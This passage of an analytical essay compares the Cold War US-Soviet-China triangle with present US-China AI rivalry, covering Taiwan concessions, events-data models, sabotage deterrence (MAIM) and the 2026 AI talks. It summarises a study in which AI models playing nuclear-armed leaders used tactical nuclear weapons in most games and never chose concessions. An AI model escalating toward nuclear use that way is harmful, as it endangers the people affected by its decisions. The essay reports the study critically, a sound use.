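The claim is weakest for Vietnam. By Chen Jian's count, China sent North Vietnam about 102,000 guns in 1970 and 189,000 in 1972. A month after Nixon left China, Hanoi began a major offensive. In July 1972, Zhou suggested to Hanoi's negotiator that South Vietnam's president could join a coalition government, and in October Hanoi stopped insisting on his removal. But by then Hanoi's offensive had failed and the Americans had mined its harbours. Washington also made a large concession by letting North Vietnamese troops stay in the South.

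On 20 May 1971, seven weeks before Kissinger flew to Beijing, the two superpowers announced that they would limit missile defences and agree on some limits for offensive weapons at the same time. Soviet leaders may already have been uneasy, because Zhou had welcomed the American table tennis team five weeks earlier. But the final terms allowed the Soviet Union more missile submarines than the United States, which does not suggest that Moscow was making concessions to win American goodwill.

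West Germany's treaty with Moscow explains the Berlin agreement better than the American opening to China does. The treaty, signed in August 1970, accepted Europe's post-war borders. Moscow badly wanted it, but West Germany would not ratify it without a satisfactory agreement on Berlin. American, Soviet and West German negotiators had been drafting that agreement in private since May 1971, before Nixon announced his trip to China. Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that the announcement eased a deadlock that had lasted months, but at most it may have brought the signing forward.

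The Sino-Soviet split probably gave Washington more leverage than the American opening to China did. On 17 March 1969, two days after the second battle at Zhenbao, Brezhnev called the Warsaw Pact's leaders to Budapest to discuss European security, but he was preoccupied with China throughout the meeting. A government facing a hostile army on one border has good reason to want quiet on the other, whatever the Americans do. *The collapsing triangle* argues that anxiety about American policy in the Far East encouraged Moscow to improve relations with the West. That is plausible, but the opening only strengthened a motive Moscow already had. The study adds that the same anxiety may later have weakened détente and contributed to the invasion of Afghanistan.

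### Did Washington concede too much on Taiwan?

Tucker thinks the opening was right but that Nixon and Kissinger "surrendered more than was necessary". Kissinger made most of his concessions in his opening statement on the first day. He said the United States would withdraw troops, give the Taiwanese independence movement no support, and run no covert operations from the island. He did not ask China to renounce force, although Washington had demanded that since the 1950s. When Zhou said Taiwan must return to China, Kissinger replied that history would probably go that way and that "we will not stand in the way of basic evolution".

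Nixon himself had doubts about the tactics. On 1 July 1971, as Kissinger was leaving for Asia, Nixon advised him not to be "so forthcoming" until it was necessary.

According to Tucker, these promises harmed both Chinese governments. Beijing expected diplomatic relations soon and Taiwan's collapse shortly afterwards, and felt cheated when neither happened. Taiwan's leaders learned of Kissinger's trip half an hour before the public did, while the Soviet ambassador had almost twelve hours' notice.

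The historian Brian Hilton replied in 2018, using documents that Tucker did not have. According to Crean's summary in *Article Review No. 853* (2019), Hilton argues that Nixon valued Taiwan as an example of successful capitalism and wanted it to survive, and that Kissinger resisted Zhou's most extreme demands. Hilton also argues that the troop withdrawals were part of a general policy of making Asian allies defend themselves. *America's Alliances After Trump* (2021) supports this, listing planned cuts of 20,000 troops in South Korea, 17,000 in Japan and 16,000 in Thailand. Crean finds the reply convincing on Nixon's intentions but objects that it ignores what Taiwan's leaders thought. They could have felt abandoned even if Nixon did not mean to abandon them.

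Washington gave too much only if Beijing would have accepted less, which depends on why China wanted the opening. If China mainly feared the Soviet Union, it would probably have settled for less on Taiwan. But if it mainly wanted Taiwan, which Lüthi considers its only interest in American contacts for the previous fifteen years, the meeting would not have happened without the concessions. Songramer Notebook's *Kissinger's secret trip to china* takes the second view and calls general agreement on Taiwan indispensable to Nixon's visit.

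The evidence justifies some of the concessions more than others. Zhou became hopeful about diplomatic relations only after Kissinger had ruled out "two Chinas", so that promise was probably necessary. Nixon gave up little by withdrawing troops because he was already reducing forces in Asia. But Kissinger did not find out what Zhou would have given in return before he dropped the demand that China renounce force. China might well have refused, but Kissinger could still have dropped the demand then.

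The bargaining over Taiwan continued. Ross argues in *International Bargaining and Domestic Politics* that shifts in the triangle changed the relative strength of Washington and Beijing, and therefore how hard Beijing pushed. Two later episodes fit this argument well. In December 1978, weeks after Vietnam had allied itself with Moscow, Deng accepted diplomatic relations with Washington even though the dispute over American arms sales to Taiwan was unresolved. In 1981 and 1982, when Washington's relations with Moscow were very bad and Brezhnev was courting Beijing, China demanded a date for ending the sales.

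### What China and the Soviet Union gained

China's most visible gains were its seat at the United Nations and wider diplomatic recognition. ChinaFile's *Mission to Mao* says that the American effort to keep China out of the UN lost credibility once Nixon announced his visit, and that countries which had loyally voted with Washington began moving their embassies to Beijing.

These gains, too, were already partly under way. In November 1970 the General Assembly voted 51 to 49 to seat Beijing and expel Taiwan, but the motion failed because an earlier American-backed ruling required a two-thirds majority. Canada and Italy had recognised Beijing that autumn. In 1971 the United States proposed seating both governments. Chiang Kai-shek resisted this for months, and even after he relented, some of his ambassadors would not ask for votes. According to Tucker, Kissinger also weakened a speech by Secretary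 of State Rogers by cutting the point that Taiwan had more people than most member states.

On 25 October the Americans lost the vote to keep the two-thirds rule by 59 to 55. They would have won if three countries had changed sides, so Kissinger's presence in Beijing could have mattered. But the resolution to expel Taiwan then passed by 76 to 35, just over two-thirds. Unless some of those 76 countries were only joining the winning side, keeping the rule would not have saved Taiwan's seat. The opening probably brought China's admission forward by a year or two.

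Protection from Moscow was worth more to China but is harder to measure. China received intelligence on the Soviet forces facing it, and Soviet leaders had to consider what Washington would do if they attacked. No available document shows that they decided against an attack for this reason after 1971.

Scores that count only friendly and hostile relationships make Moscow's position look worse than it may have felt to Brezhnev, because they leave out recognition. In *To Run the World* (2024), which draws heavily on Soviet archives, Radchenko argues that Soviet leaders wanted to be recognized as America's equals at least as much as they wanted security. On this reading, Brezhnev had his own reasons to receive Nixon. Beijing's invitation to Nixon threatened Brezhnev's prestige as well as Soviet borders, because the American president would be visiting a junior communist power first. Brezhnev's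 own summit with Nixon then gave him much of the recognition he wanted.

Defense Priorities, a Washington research organisation, has published the more ambitious claim that the opening isolated the Soviet Union and so helped to end the Cold War on good terms. The hostile border with China was certainly a burden on Moscow. But the Soviet Union had built up most of its forces there before Nixon's visit, so the Sino-Soviet split explains that burden better than the opening does.

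### Counting events among the three powers

Historians' judgments depend on which documents they find revealing. In the 1980s the political scientists Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman tried another method, turning thousands of reported actions into numbers. *Three-Way Street* (Goldstein and Freeman 1990) uses three collections of this "events data" to study the triangle from 1948 to 1989. Each record gives a date, the country that acted, the country it acted towards, and a type of action that researchers place on a scale from hostile to cooperative. For example, a border battle scores near the hostile end and a treaty near the cooperative end.

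Adding up the scores for each period gives six series, because each of the three countries acts towards two others. Goldstein and Freeman analysed them with a *vector autoregression*, a set of equations that predicts each series from the past values of all six. For American actions towards the Soviet Union, *y*₁, the equation is

*y*₁(*t*) = *c* + Σ [*a*₁(*k*) *y*₁(*t* − *k*) + *a*₂(*k*) *y*₂(*t* − *k*) + … + *a*₆(*k*) *y*₆(*t* − *k*)] + *e*(*t*)

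where the sum runs over the past periods *k*, and *e* is whatever the equation fails to predict. The coefficients separate three kinds of behaviour:

- **Routine:** American actions towards Moscow depend on earlier American actions towards Moscow (*a*₁).
- **Reciprocity:** they depend on how Moscow has recently treated the United States (*a*₂).
- **Triangular response:** they depend on something involving China (*a*₃ to *a*₆).

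If past data on relations with China improve forecasts of another pair's relations, moves in one pair have foreshadowed moves in the other. In *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations*, Goldstein and Freeman (1991) found that all three powers behaved with a fairly stable mixture of routine and reciprocity. They also found complex, asymmetrical links between the pairs, so a change in one relationship might affect a second but not vice versa. They considered this consistent with a strategic triangle. They described relations as improving over the preceding decades by "two steps forward, one step back", and examined six cooperative initiatives, including Nixon's visit to China and Gorbachev's Vladivostok speech.

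Triangular responses are less common elsewhere. *Reciprocity, Triangularity, and Cooperation in the Middle East, 1979-97* (Goldstein, Pevehouse and colleagues, 2001) applied the method to twelve pairs of adversaries and neighbours. Reciprocity was widespread, but only a few pairs, including Israel and the Palestinians, responded significantly to American actions. Neither reciprocity nor responsiveness to American actions predicted whether a pair would cooperate more in the long run.

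The Cold War results call for some caution. Six equations, each with six series, give 36 possible links, of which six are routine, six reciprocal and 24 triangular. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, about one of the 24 triangular links would look significant by chance. Using three data sets reduces this risk, but not by much if they draw on the same newspapers.

One event can also help forecast another without causing it. If Moscow expects Nixon to visit Beijing and becomes friendlier beforehand, the Soviet response will appear in the equations before its cause.

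Secrecy is a worse problem for this triangle, because events data come from public reports. Such data date Kissinger's first trip to Beijing to 15 July 1971, four days after he left the city. His briefing on Soviet missile positions, the drafts he showed to Chinese diplomats and the listening stations in Xinjiang appear late or not at all. The method is best at measuring how governments reacted to each other in public, but some of the most important moves among these three were private.

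## Applying the case to several AI powers

To use the triangle as a precedent for AI, an analyst has to decide who the powers are and what takes the place of their nuclear weapons. The analyst then has to check each mechanism separately, because one can carry over even if the others do not.

### Naming the powers

The United States and China would clearly be two of the powers in an AI triangle. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao 2026) calls them the world's two leading AI powers. A third power would have to be able to build and use the most capable systems, and by Dittmer's test its defection would have to upset the balance between the other two.

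No state meets both conditions at the end of 2026. Russia has more nuclear warheads than the United States or China, but its economy is far smaller and it has no AI models to match their best. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips but does not train leading models. In July 2026, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). These partnerships add to China's influence, but none of the partner countries could shift the balance of power by leaving.

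The precedent is harder to apply to companies, because governments owned the nuclear weapons in the triangle, while private firms build today's leading American AI models. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that the G7 governments brought AI executives to the leaders' table at their summit in Évian, France. Csernatoni (2026), in *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI*, writes that these companies keep considerable power to define the risks and the terms on which others examine them. But an American company could hardly change sides as China did in 1971, because its staff, chips and most of its data centres are within reach of American law.

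It makes more sense to count the companies as part of their state and then ask how well the state controls them. Chinese officials already ask this about the United States. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in ThePrint, says they have expressed concern about whether Washington regulates the most advanced American models enough. Semenov raised a similar concern in 1970 when he asked for measures against unauthorised missile launches.

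For now there are two AI powers, both of them among the three rival nuclear powers. Since there is no third AI power yet, most of the precedent's lessons about one are hypothetical.

### What takes the place of a nuclear force

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a strategy for governments, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang compare AI chips to uranium. They expect a nation's power to depend on how many chips it has and how capable its AI systems are. Chips are probably the best thing to count, since few companies make them and large data centres show up in satellite pictures. But a chip count is a better measure of how much AI a country can run than of how good that AI is.

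In 1969 an outsider could have misjudged the size of China's nuclear stockpile by half and still ranked the three powers correctly, but a similar error about AI might put the wrong country first. On 20 November 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China was probably many years behind in chips (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Asia Times reports that two months earlier, Chinese commentators were saying Washington had asked for talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. Both sides had reasons to overstate their own position, and nobody can settle the matter by testing the released models, because the leading companies have stronger ones that they have not released.

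AI negotiators do not yet agree on what to quantify, so they would start further back than their predecessors in nuclear arms control did. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 a single number summed up the difference between Washington and Moscow on a complete nuclear test ban.

Unlike a warhead, a trained model can also spread through copying. It is a file of numbers, called *weights*, which a thief can copy without removing the original, and some companies release their weights for free. According to Quartz (2026), the US government is considering limits on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, while Chinese authorities have discussed curbs on foreign access to China's most capable systems. A copy is of little use without the chips to run it, so theft would help a state with large data centres much more than one without them.

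Leads in AI are also short. The best open-weight Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones, whereas Brezhnev was thinking ten years ahead when he worried about China's bomb in 1973. Data centres take longer to build than models take to train, so the ranking in computing power should be steadier than the ranking in models. But governments that expect to overtake each other within months could not wait 35 days for a courier, as Nixon and Zhou did.

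The biggest difference is that the weaker side in an AI rivalry may be unable to deter the stronger one. China could have destroyed a Soviet city with a single surviving missile, however many warheads Moscow had. But the leader's AI systems might detect and block whatever the second-best AI tried.

A power lagging in AI may have nuclear weapons, as China and Russia do, and can still retaliate with those. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that nuclear deterrence would continue, but they say AI might weaken it by revealing the positions of submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by making missile defence work. A large lead in AI would frighten a nuclear rival most if it exposed hidden missiles like China's DF-3s. A third AI power without nuclear weapons would be worse off from the start.

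### Checking each mechanism

| Mechanism | What it depended on in the triangle | Does that hold for AI powers in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on a weaker rival's programme | Finding the targets, doing lasting damage and surviving the response | Partly: data centres are easy to find, but copies of a model can survive |
| Silence read as collusion | A third power that feared attack and could not ask what the others were saying | Mostly not |
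| Changing partners | A third power that was free to move and strong enough to matter | Not among AI powers; smaller states can change suppliers |
| Agreements that omit a third party | An outsider with weapons, or the means to build them | Not yet, because no agreement sets limits |

Governments can slow a rival's programme without attacking it. In June 1959 Moscow stopped its nuclear help to China, and China tested a bomb five years and four months later. The United States now restricts the chips it sells to China. The best one available under licence is Nvidia's H200, and on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including for overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Bessent, quoted by AsiaOne, says China has ordered few H200s while it tries to build its own chips, as one would expect from the history of the Chinese bomb. The comparison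 is imperfect because a bomb is a fixed goal, whereas the best chips keep improving, so a country can keep catching up and still be behind.

Russia is less likely to read silence as collusion today than China was in 1969, when China had no ambassador in Moscow and no quick channel to Washington. Putin was in Shenzhen on the day Trump and Xi discussed AI, and Russia has no reason to expect an attack on an AI programme. American allies may be more suspicious. The Korea Times reports that the trip raised new questions among them about how close Trump was getting to Xi and Putin. NATO governments had similar doubts after the Soviet-American agreement of 1973.

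Changing partners would work differently with AI because a former partner may keep the models it was given. A power that lets another use its models over the internet can cut off access as soon as relations worsen, but it can't take back weights it has handed over. A power that wants to be the pivot should therefore offer access first and weights last, if at all. Soviet leaders learned something similar in 1960, when they withdrew their specialists from China but the Chinese kept the knowledge they had gained from them.

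A Chinese-American agreement to limit the training of large models would not bind outsiders, just as the INF Treaty did not bind China. China's exemption took decades to matter, but an outsider could catch up in a year or less if the two signatories stopped advancing and it stole a copy of the best model. The counterargument is that very few outsiders have enough chips to take advantage of this, so a two-party agreement could be safe for some time.

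### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that the threat of sabotage could deter states from seeking dominance through AI, as the threat of nuclear retaliation deterred the superpowers from attacking each other. They call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM. If one state bids for dominance with a much more capable AI, its rivals lose whether or not it keeps control of the system, so they will disable the project before it succeeds. Knowing this, no state should try.

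They describe a ladder of increasingly serious steps:

1. spying on the developers;
2. covert sabotage, such as tampering with training data or making chips fail more often;
3. open cyberattacks, for example on cooling or power supplies;
4. physical attacks on data centres;
5. wider hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI.

To keep the standoff stable, they want governments to make the escalation ladder clear to each other, build data centres away from cities, allow inspections and agree not to fortify their AI projects. They take the last idea from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences.

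The comparison with nuclear retaliation is misleading in one respect, because sabotage under MAIM would be a preventive strike, carried out before any attack. The American plans of 1963–64 and the Soviet threats of 1969 are therefore better precedents. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the American plans as a sign of how far frightened governments will go. But neither government attacked, and China acquired nuclear weapons.

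AI might differ from the nuclear case in two ways. Sabotage by computer can be cheaper and easier to deny than an air raid on Baotou. The stakes could also be higher, since Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided they could tolerate a small Chinese nuclear force, while Hendrycks and colleagues think no state could tolerate a rival's superintelligence. The whole argument depends on this second difference, because a government that believes it can tolerate a rival's lead for a while has the same reasons to wait as Johnson had.

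*Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a different objection. It argues that better surveillance and security may make AI projects very hard to sabotage, leaving only the threat of missile attack, which would be dangerously unstable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats mutual sabotage as a possible default but says it is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and has enough means to disrupt it. Its historical examples include the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and the Allied sabotage of Germany's in the Second World War. These examples show that sabotage is possible, but they provide little evidence about whether *mutual* threats would keep the peace, because none of the victims could do the same in return.

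Covert sabotage is also awkward to use as a threat. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to be common knowledge, but a hacker who reveals a way into a data centre will soon find it closed, whereas a missile still works after being shown in a parade. A government could point to past successes instead of present methods, though that tells the rival less.

A victim also would not always know that it had been sabotaged, because training runs can fail without interference. The opposite mistake is possible too, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy has published a warning that governments could misread cyber incidents involving AI as intentional escalation.

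### What a third power does to the threat

Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect sabotage if *any* rival finds its AI project too risky, so more rivals should mean stronger deterrence. But each rival may prefer to let another take the risk of acting, as the Chinese marshals suspected Washington of doing in 1969.

Suppose each rival gains 2 if a dangerous project is stopped, and any rival that sabotages it loses 1. A single rival would gain a net 1 from sabotage, so its threat is believable. With two rivals, acting still brings a net 1, but waiting brings 2 if the other acts and 0 if it doesn't. Each is therefore indifferent between acting and waiting when the other has a 50% chance of acting. If both act independently with that probability, there is a one-in-four chance that neither acts.

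Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. In general, if the benefit is *b* and the cost is *c*, the probability that nobody acts is (*c*/*b*)². Adding a third power has cut the chance of sabotage from certainty to 75 per cent. The two rivals could avoid the problem by agreeing which of them will act, but Kennedy's approach to Khrushchev in 1963 shows how hard that can be.

A second rival also makes a mistaken attack more likely. If each rival has an independent 10 per cent chance of mistaking a harmless project for a dangerous one and attacking it, the chance that at least one does so is 19 per cent. A third power can therefore make sabotage of harmless projects more likely while making sabotage of dangerous ones less reliable.

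### The American-Chinese talks of 2026

Washington and Beijing held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. There were no more official talks for two years. In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to resume them.

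China and the United States settled the form of their AI talks during Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a two-way channel for AI incidents. The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

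The American version, in Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, has the same contents as the Chinese list. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese list still uses "AI". Berkowitz points out that nobody has said which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports no major breakthroughs, although analysts valued the working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

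On 10 November Bessent said that the dialogue would also include sharing testing methods (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Nine days later in Shenzhen, Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). However, Trump said that he and Xi agreed guardrails were good.

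The most specific claim came from Bessent, who said on television on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI. In the same interview, he said the agreement covered major military operations, which is much narrower. An army makes thousands of small decisions for every major operation, so a drone that picks its own target might violate the first version of the agreement but not the second. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

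The agreement also leaves out Russia, which is a large omission if the aim is to keep AI from starting a nuclear war. The three governments could fix this fairly easily, because a promise of human control doesn't require counting weapons.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* explains why summit promises may achieve little. Without agencies that can test models, define thresholds and authorise a response, leaders produce "a channel rather than a process". Kosygin's telephone line to Beijing, for example, did not help him in March 1969.

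### AI models in simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) is relevant to whether AI models would handle such a crisis more cautiously than people. It tested three models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each played the leader of a nuclear-armed state in contests over issues such as alliances, resources and regime survival. Every turn, the model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at once, and a random accident occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one.

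The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total. At least one side made nuclear threats or preparations in every game, and both sides did in 95 per cent. For each model, the table shows the percentage of its games in which it went further.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
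| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, in one game. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times through the accident rule, though it had already picked extreme actions. GPT-5.2 was so restrained in open-ended games that it lost all four against the other models, but it won six of eight when it knew there was a deadline.

Eight of the 30 actions available to the models were concessions, and no model chose one, even when losing. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. China behaved differently in 1969, when it dropped its condition about the unequal treaties and came to the talks.

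The rules may explain some of this. Every game ended with a winner, so a model that conceded ground helped its opponent win, whereas Zhou and Kosygin could both gain from their airport meeting. Developers have also since replaced all three models. The results are a good reason to want people involved in nuclear decisions, but they don't reliably predict what current systems would do.

Every game had two players. Each pair of models played six times, and each model played once against a copy of itself. The study therefore cannot show whether a model would interpret a third state's silence as collusion, or soften its threats because a third state was listening. A useful follow-up would add a third player that could publish one side's private threats, as Helms did in August 1969, and compare how often the games ended in nuclear use.

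### A hypothetical crisis among three AI powers

The following case and its numbers are hypothetical. Powers A, B and C all have nuclear weapons and advanced AI, and they are on tolerable terms. A and B have a channel for communicating about AI incidents that does not include C.

A's training run for a new system fails. Before the run, its engineers had estimated a 10 per cent chance of an ordinary failure, and its intelligence service had estimated a 5 per cent chance of sabotage by each rival. A uses the channel to ask B about the failure, and B denies responsibility and blames C.

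How strongly B's accusation counts as evidence against C depends on how likely B would be to make it under each explanation of the failure. Suppose B would accuse C nine times in ten if C were guilty, because B would probably have evidence, and just as often if B itself were guilty, to divert suspicion. If the failure were an accident, B would accuse C three times in ten.

| Cause of the failure | If B were A's only rival | With C as a third power | After B accuses C |
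|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 67% | 50% | 25% |
| Sabotage by B | 33% | 25% | 37.5% |
| Sabotage by C | – | 25% | 37.5% |

The accusation makes sabotage more likely but does not help A tell whether B or C is responsible. B also has a motive to lie, because it would become the pivot if A and C fell out while B stayed friendly with both.

C's leaders now learn that A and B have been talking urgently for two days. Nobody has told them why, and they suspect a joint move against them. They copy their best model to hidden sites and put some forces on alert, which A's analysts take as a sign of guilt. China's missile alert of October 1969 could have misled Moscow in the same way.

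If A retaliates against C at this point, there is a 62.5 per cent chance that it is punishing a government that did nothing. A would do better to tell C what it told B, ask both for a specific written denial, and check its own computer logs. Developers save copies of a model during training, so A could restart from the last good one and might lose only a few weeks. That delay seems a small loss if it avoids a war, but A's leaders will consider it serious if B is only two months behind, and some of them will argue for retaliating at once.
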